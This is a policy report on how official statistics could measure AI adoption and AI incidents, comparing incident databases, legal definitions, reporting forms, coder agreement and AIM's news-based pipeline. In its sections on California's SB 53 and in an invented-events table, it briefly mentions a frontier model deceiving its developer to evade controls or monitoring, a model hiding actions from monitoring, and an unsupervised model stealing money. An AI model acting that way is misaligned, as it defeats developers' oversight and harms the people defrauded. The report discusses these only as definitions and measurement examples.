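# Measuring AI Incidents and AI Adoption: What Official Statistics Can Offer Governments

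## What there is to measure, and who measures it now

AI adoption statistics show how many people and firms use artificial intelligence. AI incident statistics count the events in which its use or failure has led to harm. Governments that write rules for AI need both. National statistics offices measure adoption by surveying firms and households. Incident counts come mostly from a few public databases that collect news stories and other public documents. For most kinds of harm, nobody connects the two by publishing how much harm AI does per use.

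### Surveys and collections

A national statistics office is part of the government but has unusual protections from it. Under the UN Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which the General Assembly adopted in 2014, each office should choose its methods on professional grounds alone, publish them, and keep what it learns about any person or firm strictly confidential. The UN Statistics Division, in *The Basis of Official Statistics* (2025), adds that the law should let an office compel answers to particular surveys, backed by fines if necessary. A firm has to answer these surveys, and in exchange the office adds its answer to a total and never gives it to a regulator.

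The UN Statistics Division's *Handbook on Management and Organization of National Statistical Systems* (2025) describes three ways statistical offices get data. They can ask people and firms directly, use records that other agencies keep for their own purposes, or use commercial and other outside data. In a census, they ask everyone. Surveying a representative sample costs far less and is good enough for trends, though the sample may be too small to give reliable figures for small areas or groups.

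A sample works because the office starts from a list of the whole population, such as every registered business, and picks from it at random. Suppose 1,000 firms answer and 180 of them use AI. The office can then estimate that 18% of all firms use AI, with a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points either way. Both figures depend on the 820 firms that answered "no" as much as on the 180 that answered "yes".

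An event enters an incident database only if something went wrong and people noticed it, wrote about it and filed it. The entries are not drawn from a list of all AI uses, so the number of events in the world cannot be calculated from the number of entries. The people who run such databases acknowledge this limit. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell researchers that the collection is not a census of AI harm, and that a lack of records for a country or an industry is not evidence that no incidents occurred there.

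The databases should be kept alongside surveys because they can include harms too rare for a survey to detect. If a certain harm strikes one firm in 50,000, a random sample of 1,000 firms will almost certainly miss it, but a newspaper may report it. The database entry will also name the system and describe what happened, which a tick-box survey question cannot do.

### The main bodies

The US Census Bureau asks firms about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, sets common concepts and methods so that member states' figures can be compared. National authorities collect the data, with a few exceptions, according to the European Commission's *Statistics* page.

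The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, works on measuring both AI incidents and AI adoption. Its *AI Incidents* page says it develops shared definitions of incidents and a common framework for reporting them. It also runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which began in 2023 and automatically finds events in news from around the world.

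Two older collections rely on people. The AI Incident Database (AIID) grew out of a 2018 spreadsheet, according to its director's talk at a US government workshop (McGregor 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). Anyone may submit a report, and human editors review it. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the database. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) started in June 2019 as one professional's private study of reputational risk, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* entry. It is independent of government and industry, and covers controversies as well as harms.

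AIM holds about six times as many incidents as AIID, although both draw largely on news. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found 1,460 incidents in AIID and 9,218 in AIM, plus 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to an incident. Part of the reason for the difference is who does the collecting. The AI Incident Database's *About* page credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents; the next named contributor has 93. If Atherton took a year off, the count would probably fall even if AI had become no safer.

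### Adoption, exposure and harm

Adoption is the share of firms or people who use AI at all, so it doesn't measure how much they use it. An accountant who once asked a chatbot to tidy up an email counts the same as an insurer that runs every claim through a model. Once nine in ten firms use AI, adoption has little room to rise, but the amount of use may still grow tenfold.

Adoption does not capture exposure, which is the number of opportunities for a given harm to occur. For crashes of self-driving cars, the natural unit is miles driven. For bad advice to people who are thinking of suicide, it is conversations about suicide, which are a small fraction of all conversations with chatbots. Each harm therefore needs its own measure of exposure.

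Harm here means the number of harmful events that happened, whether or not anyone recorded them. This count treats a small fraud and a death alike, so severity needs to be handled separately. The harm rate is harm divided by exposure. When exposure is high, even a low rate can mean a lot of harm. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that some chatbots have millions of monthly users, so even a small chance of a false answer can affect thousands of people.

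No single body measures adoption, harm and exposure. Statistics offices measure adoption, and incident databases cover only the harms that reach them. Most data on exposure is in the logs of the companies that run the systems, and Mengesha and colleagues note that outsiders cannot see it for most kinds of harm.

### One count, three causes

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three things:

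**recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability**

The first two factors multiply to give the number of harmful events, and the third is the chance that any one of them is recorded. Mengesha and colleagues and Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, both name these three factors. The two teams share three authors, so their agreement does little to confirm the identity, but it is true by definition and does not need confirmation.

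Take an invented chatbot that answers medical questions. In its first year people hold 10 million conversations with it, and one in 100,000 ends in harm. That makes 100 harmful events. One in five reaches the database, which shows 20 incidents. The next year it shows 60. Here are three ways to get there:

| | Conversations | Harmful events per 100,000 | Harmful events | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
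|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 1 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Use tripled | 30 million | 1 | 300 | 20% | 60 |
| Harm per use tripled | 10 million | 3 | 300 | 20% | 60 |
| The press took notice | 10 million | 1 | 100 | 60% | 60 |

These years look the same in the last column, but they call for different responses. If use tripled, the product is as safe as before but three times as many people are hurt, and a government concerned about this would look at who has access and for what purpose. If harm per use tripled, something went wrong with the product, perhaps in an update, and someone should investigate. If the press began to pay more attention, no more people were harmed than before. The misleading figure was the first year's 20, which left out 80 events, and the database has since become more complete.

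In real years, the three changes happen together. Use could grow sixfold while the harm rate halves, and the database would again show 60 incidents. Or use could grow ninefold at an unchanged harm rate while journalists lose interest and the share of harmful events recorded falls to a third of what it was. The database would still show 60, but 900 harmful events would have occurred.

Exposure data alone do not solve this. Dividing 60 by the number of conversations gives the harm rate multiplied by the reporting probability, with no way to separate the two. Comparing one year with the next helps if the reporting probability stays constant, because it then cancels out of the ratio. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this assumption, but it is a strong one for databases built from news reports. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes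 and shows that the share of coverage rises for some themes, falls for others and fluctuates for the rest.

The identity also assumes a clean record, with no more than one entry for each event. But Mengesha and colleagues found AIID entries that each covered hundreds of instances of a harm, and AIM can split one event into several entries when the coverage lasts for weeks. The count may therefore rise simply because the collector has changed how it divides events into entries.

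A real case looks much like the invented one. Mengesha and colleagues asked how often chatbots encourage self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when American users bring the subject up. AIID held two individual cases for 2024 and six for 2025. Using company and survey figures, the team estimated that such conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, while those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. On those estimates, the harm rate fell from 60% to 33%, even though total harm grew by two thirds. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's published figures to every rival chatbot. The recorded cases are also mostly suicides and injuries, a far narrower category than bad replies. Still, the best available evidence suggests that chatbots were getting less dangerous to confide in, whereas a reader of the raw count would have concluded the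 opposite.

### What governments want the figures for

The UN Statistics Division writes that governments are the largest users of official statistics, and that they use them to shape policies and to check whether those policies produce the planned results. For AI incidents, the OECD adds a third purpose, which is spotting new risks as they appear. A questionnaire from Mengesha and colleagues provides some direct evidence of demand. Of the 44 AI risk professionals who answered it, 95% said they would use other people's trend estimates if the method was sound. But only four of the 44 worked in government, and people who work on AI risk are likely to want more data about it anyway.

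Setting priorities means comparing different harms. The figures can be crude, because if one harm is ten times as common as another, an error of a factor of two in either will not change their order. But the comparison fails if some harms are much more likely to be reported than others, and they are. A government that ranks harms by raw counts will therefore rank them by newsworthiness. A fatal crash of a driverless car attracts reporters and a regulator. Mengesha and colleagues contrast such cases with a credit-scoring model in a country where English is not the main language. The model penalises people from certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, and no one ever identifies the pattern.

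Judging whether a rule worked requires much more precise figures, although a steady bias does not matter because the comparison is between the same harm before and after. The main difficulty is small numbers. If 20 incidents are recorded in a typical year, chance alone will produce anything from 12 to 29 in about 19 years out of 20, so the effect of a rule that prevented a fifth of the harm could not be distinguished from chance. Rules about AI also often change how much is reported. Suppose a new law cuts the chatbot's harm rate by a third and also requires companies to report incidents, which doubles the share recorded. Recorded incidents would rise from 20 to about 27, and the law would wrongly appear to have failed.

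For early warning, the requirements are reversed. Speed matters most, the level hardly matters, and a false alarm does little harm if the response is only to look more closely. Abraham and colleagues argue that decisions about AI, like those in an epidemic, have to be made without waiting for perfect data, and they treat the first scattered cases of a new harm as a separate warning stage. But those cases tend to be reported late. For the 75 self-driving incidents they took from AIID, the average reporting delay was 170 days.

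## Defining an AI incident and recording it

Collectors of incident statistics count an event only if it meets their definition of an incident, and the main collectors use different definitions. No definition was generally accepted as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Collectors must also decide how many incidents a single faulty system has caused, which facts to record about each incident, and how to sort incidents by type of harm. Any of these decisions can change the total even if the amount of harm stays the same.

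### Five definitions

The OECD wrote its definition for countries to share. Under Perset and Aranda's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), an AI incident happens when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these:

- injury, or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
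- harm to property, communities or the environment

The notes to the definition make these headings very broad. Health includes mental health, property includes money, and rights include a person's reputation and cover hate speech and false information. Deliberate misuse counts, and so does harm that occurs before release, as when a developer infringes copyright by training a model on protected material.

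The same paper defines a hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. This includes near misses and any AI-related risk that could result in one of the listed harms, so the definition sets no lower limit on what counts. A near-collision happens at a particular time and place, but a flaw in a training dataset is a "circumstance" that may last for years, and nobody knows how many such flaws exist. It's therefore unclear whether a count of hazards has a true value to estimate, as a count of incidents does.

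The AI Incident Database (AIID) counts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The database's *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026) explains that its founders chose "incident" because "accident" and "failure" leave out intended harm, while "hazard" and "vulnerability" do not describe events. To decide whether an AI system is implicated, Atherton and McGregor have the editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. They also limit near harm to cases where something outside the system prevented the injury. It is a near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. A risk with no event attached goes into a separate class called "issues".

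*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists AIAAIC's definition alongside the others. It covers a sudden disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that becomes public and causes or could cause harm. The condition about becoming public is awkward for statistics, because an event that nobody hears about does not count as an incident. The reporting probability is then 100% by definition, which makes it useless for estimating how many events were missed.

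The two legal definitions are narrower. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act does not use the word "serious" in the part about rights. The OECD's own definition of a serious incident, modelled on a draft of the Act, does require a violation of rights to be serious. A minor breach of fundamental rights could therefore be a serious incident under the Act but an ordinary one under the OECD's definition.

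California's SB 53 applies only to frontier models, meaning those whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
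- loss of control of a model causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

California defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading control. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, adopts California's definition. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of the act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

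### Where the definitions part

| | Does potential harm count? | How severe? | AI's part in the harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | No, that is a hazard | Any level | Direct or indirect | Not specified |
| AIID incident | Near harm only | More than inconvenience | Harm unlikely to have happened the same way without AI | An allegation in a public source |
| AIAAIC incident | Yes | Disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | Not specified | Event must be public |
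| EU serious incident | No | Serious, except for breaches of rights | Direct or indirect | Not specified |
| SB 53 critical safety incident | Only when a model deceives its developer | Death, injury or catastrophic risk | Causes, or materially contributes | Not specified |

Incident totals depend heavily on whether potential harm counts. Coders classified 100 records in the AI Incident Database (AIID) under an early taxonomy and found that harm occurred in 41, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. All 100 count as incidents in the AIID, but only between 41 and 85 would count under the OECD's definition.

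Indirect causation is harder to classify. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a company that collects employee data for an AI project and exposes it through poor access controls. AIID excludes this case because no AI component caused the leak. The OECD's wording arguably covers it, though, because the *development* of an AI system indirectly led to a breach of privacy.

Incident databases and legal definitions differ in the proof they require. AIID records allegations without judging them. The OECD's definition requires harm that AI actually led to, but its monitor, AIM, takes events from the news, and the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* warns that nobody at the OECD independently verifies the articles. In practice, AIM therefore counts allegations too. The legal definitions do not cover allegations, so somebody has to conclude that the AI contributed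 before a case belongs in the official total.

The next table applies each definition, as worded, to five invented events. It assumes that the press covered all of them.

| | OECD | AIID | AIAAIC | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A caller with a cloned voice tricks a clerk into sending €40,000 | Incident | Incident | Incident | Only if the loss is "serious harm to property" | No |
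| A man takes his own life after long conversations with a chatbot | Incident, if the chatbot contributed | Incident, if his family alleges that it contributed | Incident | Serious incident, if the chatbot contributed | Only as a "loss of control", which the law does not define |
| A hiring tool marks down women for two years | Incident | Incident | Doubtful, as nothing sudden happened | Serious incident, if it breached EU law on fundamental rights | No |
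| A driverless car runs a red light and a cyclist swerves clear | Hazard | Incident | Probably | No | No |
| A frontier model hides its actions from its developer's monitoring, and nobody is hurt | Hazard | Usually an issue | Perhaps, as potential harm | No | Critical safety incident, if it shows materially higher catastrophic risk |

Of these five events, AIID would record four as incidents and the OECD three. The EU's definition excludes the event that best fits California's, so the two legal regimes might have no cases in common among them. Small details can also change the classification. If the clerk's bank had stopped the payment, AIID would still record an incident, but the OECD would record a hazard.

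Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether anyone should standardise the definitions. There is good reason for laws to keep narrow ones, because each definition triggers a duty to report and somebody has to read the reports. A statistics office has different needs. It can't get a broad count from a narrow collection, but it can get a narrow count from a broad one, as long as each record shows whether harm occurred, how bad it was and what the AI contributed.

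### One incident or ten thousand

If one fault in a lender's model causes it to wrongly refuse loans to 10,000 people, the OECD's definition allows this to be counted as one incident or 10,000, because an incident can be a single event or a "series of events".

The choice affects severity as well as number. Perset and Aranda point out that small incidents can add up to a serious one, so the refusals could be 10,000 ordinary incidents or one serious incident. In California, the choice could determine whether a company has anything to report. If a frontier model with nobody supervising it stole $1 million from each of 1,200 companies, the total loss of $1.2 billion would pass the threshold for a catastrophe if the thefts were counted as one incident, but not if each was counted separately.

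The number of faults and the number of people harmed can also move in opposite directions. If ten faulty models each harm 100 people in one year, and five each harm 1,000 the next, the number of faults halves while the number of people harmed grows fivefold. This could easily happen as more companies build their products on the same few models.

AIID's editors decide case by case how to record each report, guided by some rules. A new article, lawsuit or investigation about a known event goes into the existing record. A separate event becomes a "variant" of an existing incident if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm. Anything else that qualifies as an incident gets a new record. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) introduced variants because some models produce thousands of similar events, and proposed an identifier with one number for the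 incident and another for the variant. A researcher who had both numbers for every event could count either incidents or variants.

The rules have exceptions. Editors may open a new record for what is technically a variant if merging it would hide a distinct place, actor or piece of history. They may also keep one record for a whole disinformation campaign and another for a single video within it, so a total of the records counts the video twice.

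Paeth and colleagues describe how records in the AI Incident Database (AIID) can vary in how much they cover. One record covers the entire Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. Another record covers a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal crashes, while some other crashes involving the same kinds of car have their own records.

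The Dutch case is also hard to date. Nobody knows exactly when the algorithm entered the process, and it is difficult to say when the harm to a family ended. AIID gives each incident one principal date, preferably that of the event or of the first harm. If editors cannot establish either, they use the date of the lawsuit or the first news report. Five years of discrimination may therefore be recorded under a single date, in the first year or in the year somebody sued.

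A simple remedy is to record three numbers for each entry: the faults, the separate events and the people harmed. Governments could then use whichever number suited the question. The number of faults matters most to an engineer or a regulator with products to fix, and the number of people harmed matters most to a health ministry. Many entries would have to give the number of people harmed as a range or as unknown.

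### The OECD's reporting form

The OECD has tried to settle which facts an incident record should contain. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, began with four existing schemes: AIID, AIM, the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems and its portal for product recalls. These yielded 88 candidate criteria. The team kept ten that appeared in at least three of the four schemes, and added 19 that covered something the ten had missed. Seven of the resulting 29 are mandatory.

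| Dimension | Candidates | Kept | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 | 2 |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| AI model | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Other information | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The biggest cuts were to technical detail, which most people who report an incident wouldn't know anyway. The table shows how a rejected job applicant might fill in the form for the hiring tool above, with some invented details. It leaves out nine optional criteria that this applicant would probably skip, such as usage rights and steps to reproduce the incident.

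| Criterion | Mandatory? | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Yes | CV-screening tool marked down women at a supermarket chain |
| Description | Yes | The tool scored applicants for warehouse jobs and gave lower scores to women with the same experience as men |
| How the AI relates to the incident | Yes | Direct cause |
| Submitter | Yes | Name and email; affected stakeholder |
| Supporting material | Yes | Link to a tribunal ruling |
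| Severity | Yes | Incident |
| Harm type | Yes | Human or fundamental rights; economic/property |
| Date of first known occurrence | No | 3 March 2025 |
| Country | No | Ireland |
| System name and version | No | *(blank)* |
| Developer or deployer | No | The supermarket chain |
| Quantification of harm | No | 1,900 people affected |
| Affected stakeholders | No | Workers |
| Industry | No | Retail trade |
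| Business function | No | Human resource management |
| Breadth of deployment | No | Narrow (one company) |
| Link to training data | No | *(blank)* |
| Task of the system | No | Forecasting/prediction |
| Level of autonomy | No | Low (human in the loop) |
| Action taken | No | Ceasing: the chain withdrew the tool |

The applicant could have stopped after the first seven rows and still sent a complete report. It would have been enough for a reader who wanted to know what happened, but of little use to a statistician, who needs the date, the country and the name of the system.

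The office can't measure a trend in incidents unless each record has a date. If it used the date each report arrived, a burst of late reports about old events would look like a rise in new harm.

An incident report can be counted in national figures only if it names a country. If an international file holds 200 reports for the year, of which 30 name Spain and 80 name no country, Spain's count could be anywhere from 30 to 110. Perset and colleagues themselves list country among the ten criteria that recur across existing schemes, so it is a little surprising that country is optional.

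The system's name may be the most damaging omission from an incident report. The name is often the best clue that a journalist and a victim have reported the same event, and without it a statistical office may count the event twice. The office also needs the name to relate harm to exposure, because measures such as miles driven or conversations held apply to particular products. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) proposes linking incident reports to public registries of AI systems, which would help to trace a system over its whole life. A report can be linked this way only if it identifies the system.

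The gaps in incident records will not be random. A victim usually knows the date and the country but may not know which model a company used, while the company knows but may prefer not to say. A researcher who keeps only the complete records will therefore have a sample that depends on who reported the incidents.

Perset and colleagues made most criteria optional to keep reporting simple. This is a fair concern, because a long compulsory form could discourage people from reporting, but a date and a country take seconds to enter. The framework lets national bodies make more criteria mandatory, so they could require an answer to all three questions while accepting "don't know". For dates, Sidhu and colleagues describe a form on which people mark the date as known, estimated or unknown, which would be better than a blank.

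California's incident form covers only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of the model. The European Commission's template, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, has fields for start, end and detection dates and for product identifiers such as serial numbers. It does not define "end date", which could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

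The OECD's severity question lets the submitter tick more than one of its five options, which are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. Each country may also decide what counts as serious. An office that wants comparable figures would therefore do better to ask about deaths, injuries and money lost, and to assign the severity level itself.

### Sorting incidents by harm

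Governments usually want to know about particular kinds of AI incident, such as fraud, injuries or discrimination, so the records have to be sorted into categories. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, which involves observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, such as discrimination. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy instead classifies technical causes and marks each label as "known" or "potential". The MIT AI Risk Repository has one scheme for causes (who or what was responsible, whether it was intentional, and when it happened) and another for domains of risk.

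The hiring tool could thus be labelled an intangible harm, a case of biased training data and an instance of discrimination. These labels don't conflict, because they describe different aspects of the incident, and Sidhu and colleagues don't object to keeping several taxonomies side by side. But totals are unreliable when they combine labels that cover different parts of the database. By 2024, CSET's taxonomy covered 214 of AIID's more than 750 incidents, and the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy covered 188. CSET's labels take a lot of work because two annotators classify each incident independently before a review, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page. The MIT labels take much less because Simon Mylius generated them automatically, according to the database's *MIT* page.

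Counts by harm type can also mislead, because the OECD's form lets a submitter tick several types for one incident, so the totals for each type add up to more than the number of incidents. The harm types also don't match the four parts of the OECD's definition of an incident. "Reputational" harm, for example, falls under rights if the victim is a person and under property if it is a company.

### How far coders agree

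If two people read the same record and choose different labels, the published figure depends on who did the reading. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The correction matters most for rare categories. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators labelled 300 records by how people had responded to an incident. Two of the 32 categories show the problem:

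| | Both chose it | Only first coder | Only second coder | Neither | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court and law enforcement interventions | 50 | 5 | 3 | 242 | 97% | 0.91 |
| Conflict of interest protections | 1 | 2 | 7 | 290 | 97% | 0.17 |

The coders agreed on 97% of the records for both categories, but for conflicts of interest, nearly all of those were records where they agreed that the category did not apply. The first coder found three cases and the second found eight. A new kind of harm is also rare at first, which is when a government would want to know about it.

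When people code the harm itself, their agreement is middling. Two people independently coded 150 of the 1,331 incidents involving children in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026). Their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm and moderate on how the system had failed. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three authors coded five incidents and scored between 0.65 and 0.78 on an agreement index. They differed most over harm, a subject on which one of them had far more background than the other two.

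Mengesha and colleagues tested whether people and a language model agreed on which records fitted the harm they wanted to count. For injuries from autonomous vehicles, the average kappa was 0.56 between two people and 0.69 between the model and a person. For chatbots, the figures were 0.68 and 0.81. These results suggest that a human coder's labels are not a very reliable standard for judging other labels. The team tried only one model, once, so the study offers little evidence about whether another model would give the same labels.

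Agreement can be far higher when the task is narrow. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for engineers who sorted failures of a running AI service into four root causes, using a rulebook they had tested and revised. The check covered only 31 incidents, and the engineers were classifying technical faults, which are easier to classify than harm to society. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement about harm but did not remove it, partly because annotators differ in cultural and personal experience.

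Severity may be the hardest thing to agree on. For *Farsight* (2024), seven raters judged 895 harms that AI applications might cause, with three raters for each. Average agreement (kappa) was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. These harms were imagined, and the raters only rated how strongly they agreed that "this harm is severe", so agreement should be higher for real incidents with known injuries. Clearer criteria might also help. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) with quantifiable criteria. But the EU's definition depends on the word "serious", and people who apply it without such criteria will probably disagree about which incidents qualify.

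Coding errors also tend to flatten trends. Suppose a database adds 1,000 records a year, and fraud accounts for 100 of them in the first year and 50 in the second. A coder who misses a fifth of the fraud cases and wrongly labels 3% of the other records as fraud will report 107 cases in the first year and about 69 in the second, a drop of 36% when fraud actually fell by half. An office could correct for this if it knew the error rates, which is a good reason to have a second person code a random sample every year and to publish the results.

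### When the categories change

A series break occurs when a statistic jumps because the method changed. AI incident data already have several. In November 2024, the OECD changed how AIM classifies events and began relabelling older records to match. Until that work is complete, a chart that crosses the date mixes two methods. The MIT domain taxonomy had 23 subdomains when the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* described it, and has 24 in the version that Sidhu and colleagues cite. A company's incident count may also rise without any new incident when AIID's editors merge two entries for that company.

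The law will produce more breaks in the series. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. If the legislature raises the threshold, incidents involving models that fall below it will drop out of the statistics. Even if the threshold stays the same, the series may not be steady, because more models will pass 10²⁶ operations as computing gets cheaper.

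Keeping the same categories doesn't work for long either. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

When a change of definition breaks a series, a statistics office can link the old and new figures by applying both definitions for a while. If the old definition gives 200 incidents for a year and the new one gives 260, the office can multiply earlier figures by 1.3. This assumes that the mix of incidents was the same in earlier years. If the extra 60 were all near misses involving driverless cars, the adjustment would add near misses to years when hardly any such cars were on the road.

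The better option is to recode the old records under the new rules, which requires enough detail about each event. AIID keeps the full text of its sources, so a coder in 2030 could apply a category that nobody had thought of in 2026. The OECD's form preserves some of this detail by requiring a description and supporting material, but a later coder can recover the date, country and system only if the submitter mentioned them.

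## Counting incidents from news reports

Most public records of AI incidents come from news stories. AIM's automatic search is faster than AIID's human editing and covers far more news, but its total is a poor measure of the number of separate incidents.

### How AIM finds incidents

AIM gets its news from Event Registry, a platform that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into "events". According to the OECD's description of the method, AIM takes only events that Event Registry has tagged with an AI concept, such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition". That leaves about 1,000 events a day. AIM may therefore miss an incident if no article mentions AI, for example if the articles say only that a benefits office's "computer system" wrongly cut people's payments.

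Two language models then sort the events. GPT-4o mini, the smaller one, reads Event Registry's summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to AI incidents or hazards. GPT-4o labels each remaining event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated, so it can remove events that the smaller model wrongly kept. It doesn't check the discarded events, so any that were discarded by mistake stay excluded.

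Most AI news has nothing to do with harm, so even a low error rate can make the count inaccurate. Suppose 25 of the 1,000 daily events are real incidents or hazards, and the models catch 90% of them but also wrongly accept 1% of the other 975. AIM would gain about 22 correct entries and 10 wrong ones each day, so about three in ten would be wrong. These error rates are invented because the OECD's description of the method does not include real ones.

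Next, the models classify each article in the event separately, using its text instead of the summary. The most common label among the articles becomes the event's label. In the OECD's example, an event first labeled an incident has three articles, and it becomes a hazard because two of them are labeled "hazard". If no article qualifies as an incident or a hazard, AIM drops the event. This step should catch mistakes caused by a bad summary, but every article has the same weight, so two opinion pieces about what might happen next could outweigh a reporter's account of an injury.

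Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and the severity. It uses three articles from different outlets, and AIM picks them by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country. The model does this when the entry is created, so if an injured person dies a week later, the entry may still describe an injury.

In the last step, AIM merges entries about the same event. It converts each new summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then finds the ten existing entries whose numbers are closest and uses o3-mini to check whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, AIM creates a new entry.

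The whole process runs every day on events that are one to four days old, and AIM adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that articles published later are likely to become a separate event. Four days is enough for a car crash, which newspapers tend to cover immediately, but too short for a suicide that they report as a death in February, a lawsuit in June, a court ruling in October and a settlement the following spring. AIM will record that suicide as four incidents unless the merging step links them.

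### Ten a day or thirty

The OECD says in one place that its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) detects "around 10" incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it detects an average of 30. The higher figure seems closer to the current rate, judging by AIM's running total. AIM listed about 18,579 incidents and hazards on 22 October 2026 (according to an earlier OECD copy of the list), about 18,935 on 10 November and about 19,660 on 5 December. It therefore grew by about 19 entries a day in the first interval and 29 in the second, or about 25 a day overall. These are net figures, and the OECD's continuing work on older records may have added some entries and removed others.

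The newest entries on 5 December suggest that the increase came from more alarming news. AI is unlikely to have become 50% more harmful in a few weeks. Four of the top 17 entries came from the same story, that AI had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Two covered the fall in the price of Bitcoin, one covered a fund that the crypto exchange Binance had set up in response, and one covered Google and Mozilla's decision to drop an encryption standard.

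Eleven of the 17 entries were hazards, and none of these was a near miss. They included warnings from the head of MI6 and from Bill Gates, and Tesla's plan to have its cars drive themselves worldwide by 2027. Hazards made up 37% of AIM when Mengesha and colleagues recorded its size earlier in the year. Seventeen entries are too few to establish a trend, but they show how a week of alarming headlines can raise the number of hazards even when nobody has come close to being hurt. A government that wants to measure harm should exclude hazards from its count.

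The method may also have changed. The OECD's written description was the same in December 2026 as in September 2025, and it allows three labels: incident, hazard and unrelated. But the explanations attached to AIM's entries in late 2026 also refer to "Complementary Information", which covers updates and responses to past incidents, and to "Beneficial Use". The extra labels are probably an improvement, since they should keep some follow-up stories out of the count. But if the OECD introduced them partway through, the series has a break whose date is not given in the written description. An earlier break, in November 2024, when language models replaced an older kind of machine learning, is documented.

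### One event, several entries

AIM's list contains errors that push the count up and others that push it down. These examples come from October and December 2026:

| Entries in AIM | What the news was | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Two hazards, 4 December | One fall in the price of Bitcoin | Counts it twice |
| An incident on 21 October and a hazard on 22 October | AI found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites | Puts one discovery in both totals |
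| One hazard, 5 December | Samsung's plans for a robot, proposed Chinese rules on emotional attachment to robots, and the Chinese company Norinco's military robots | Merges three separate stories |
| One incident, 4 December | AI-enabled fraud in Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year | Counts a whole country's frauds as one |
| One incident, 5 December | Bank staff and police stopped an 81-year-old man in Taiwan from losing money to a scammer | Counts a harm that did not happen |
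| One incident, 22 October | Ukrainian drones damaged Russian data centres that run AI | Counts harm done to AI systems, not by them |

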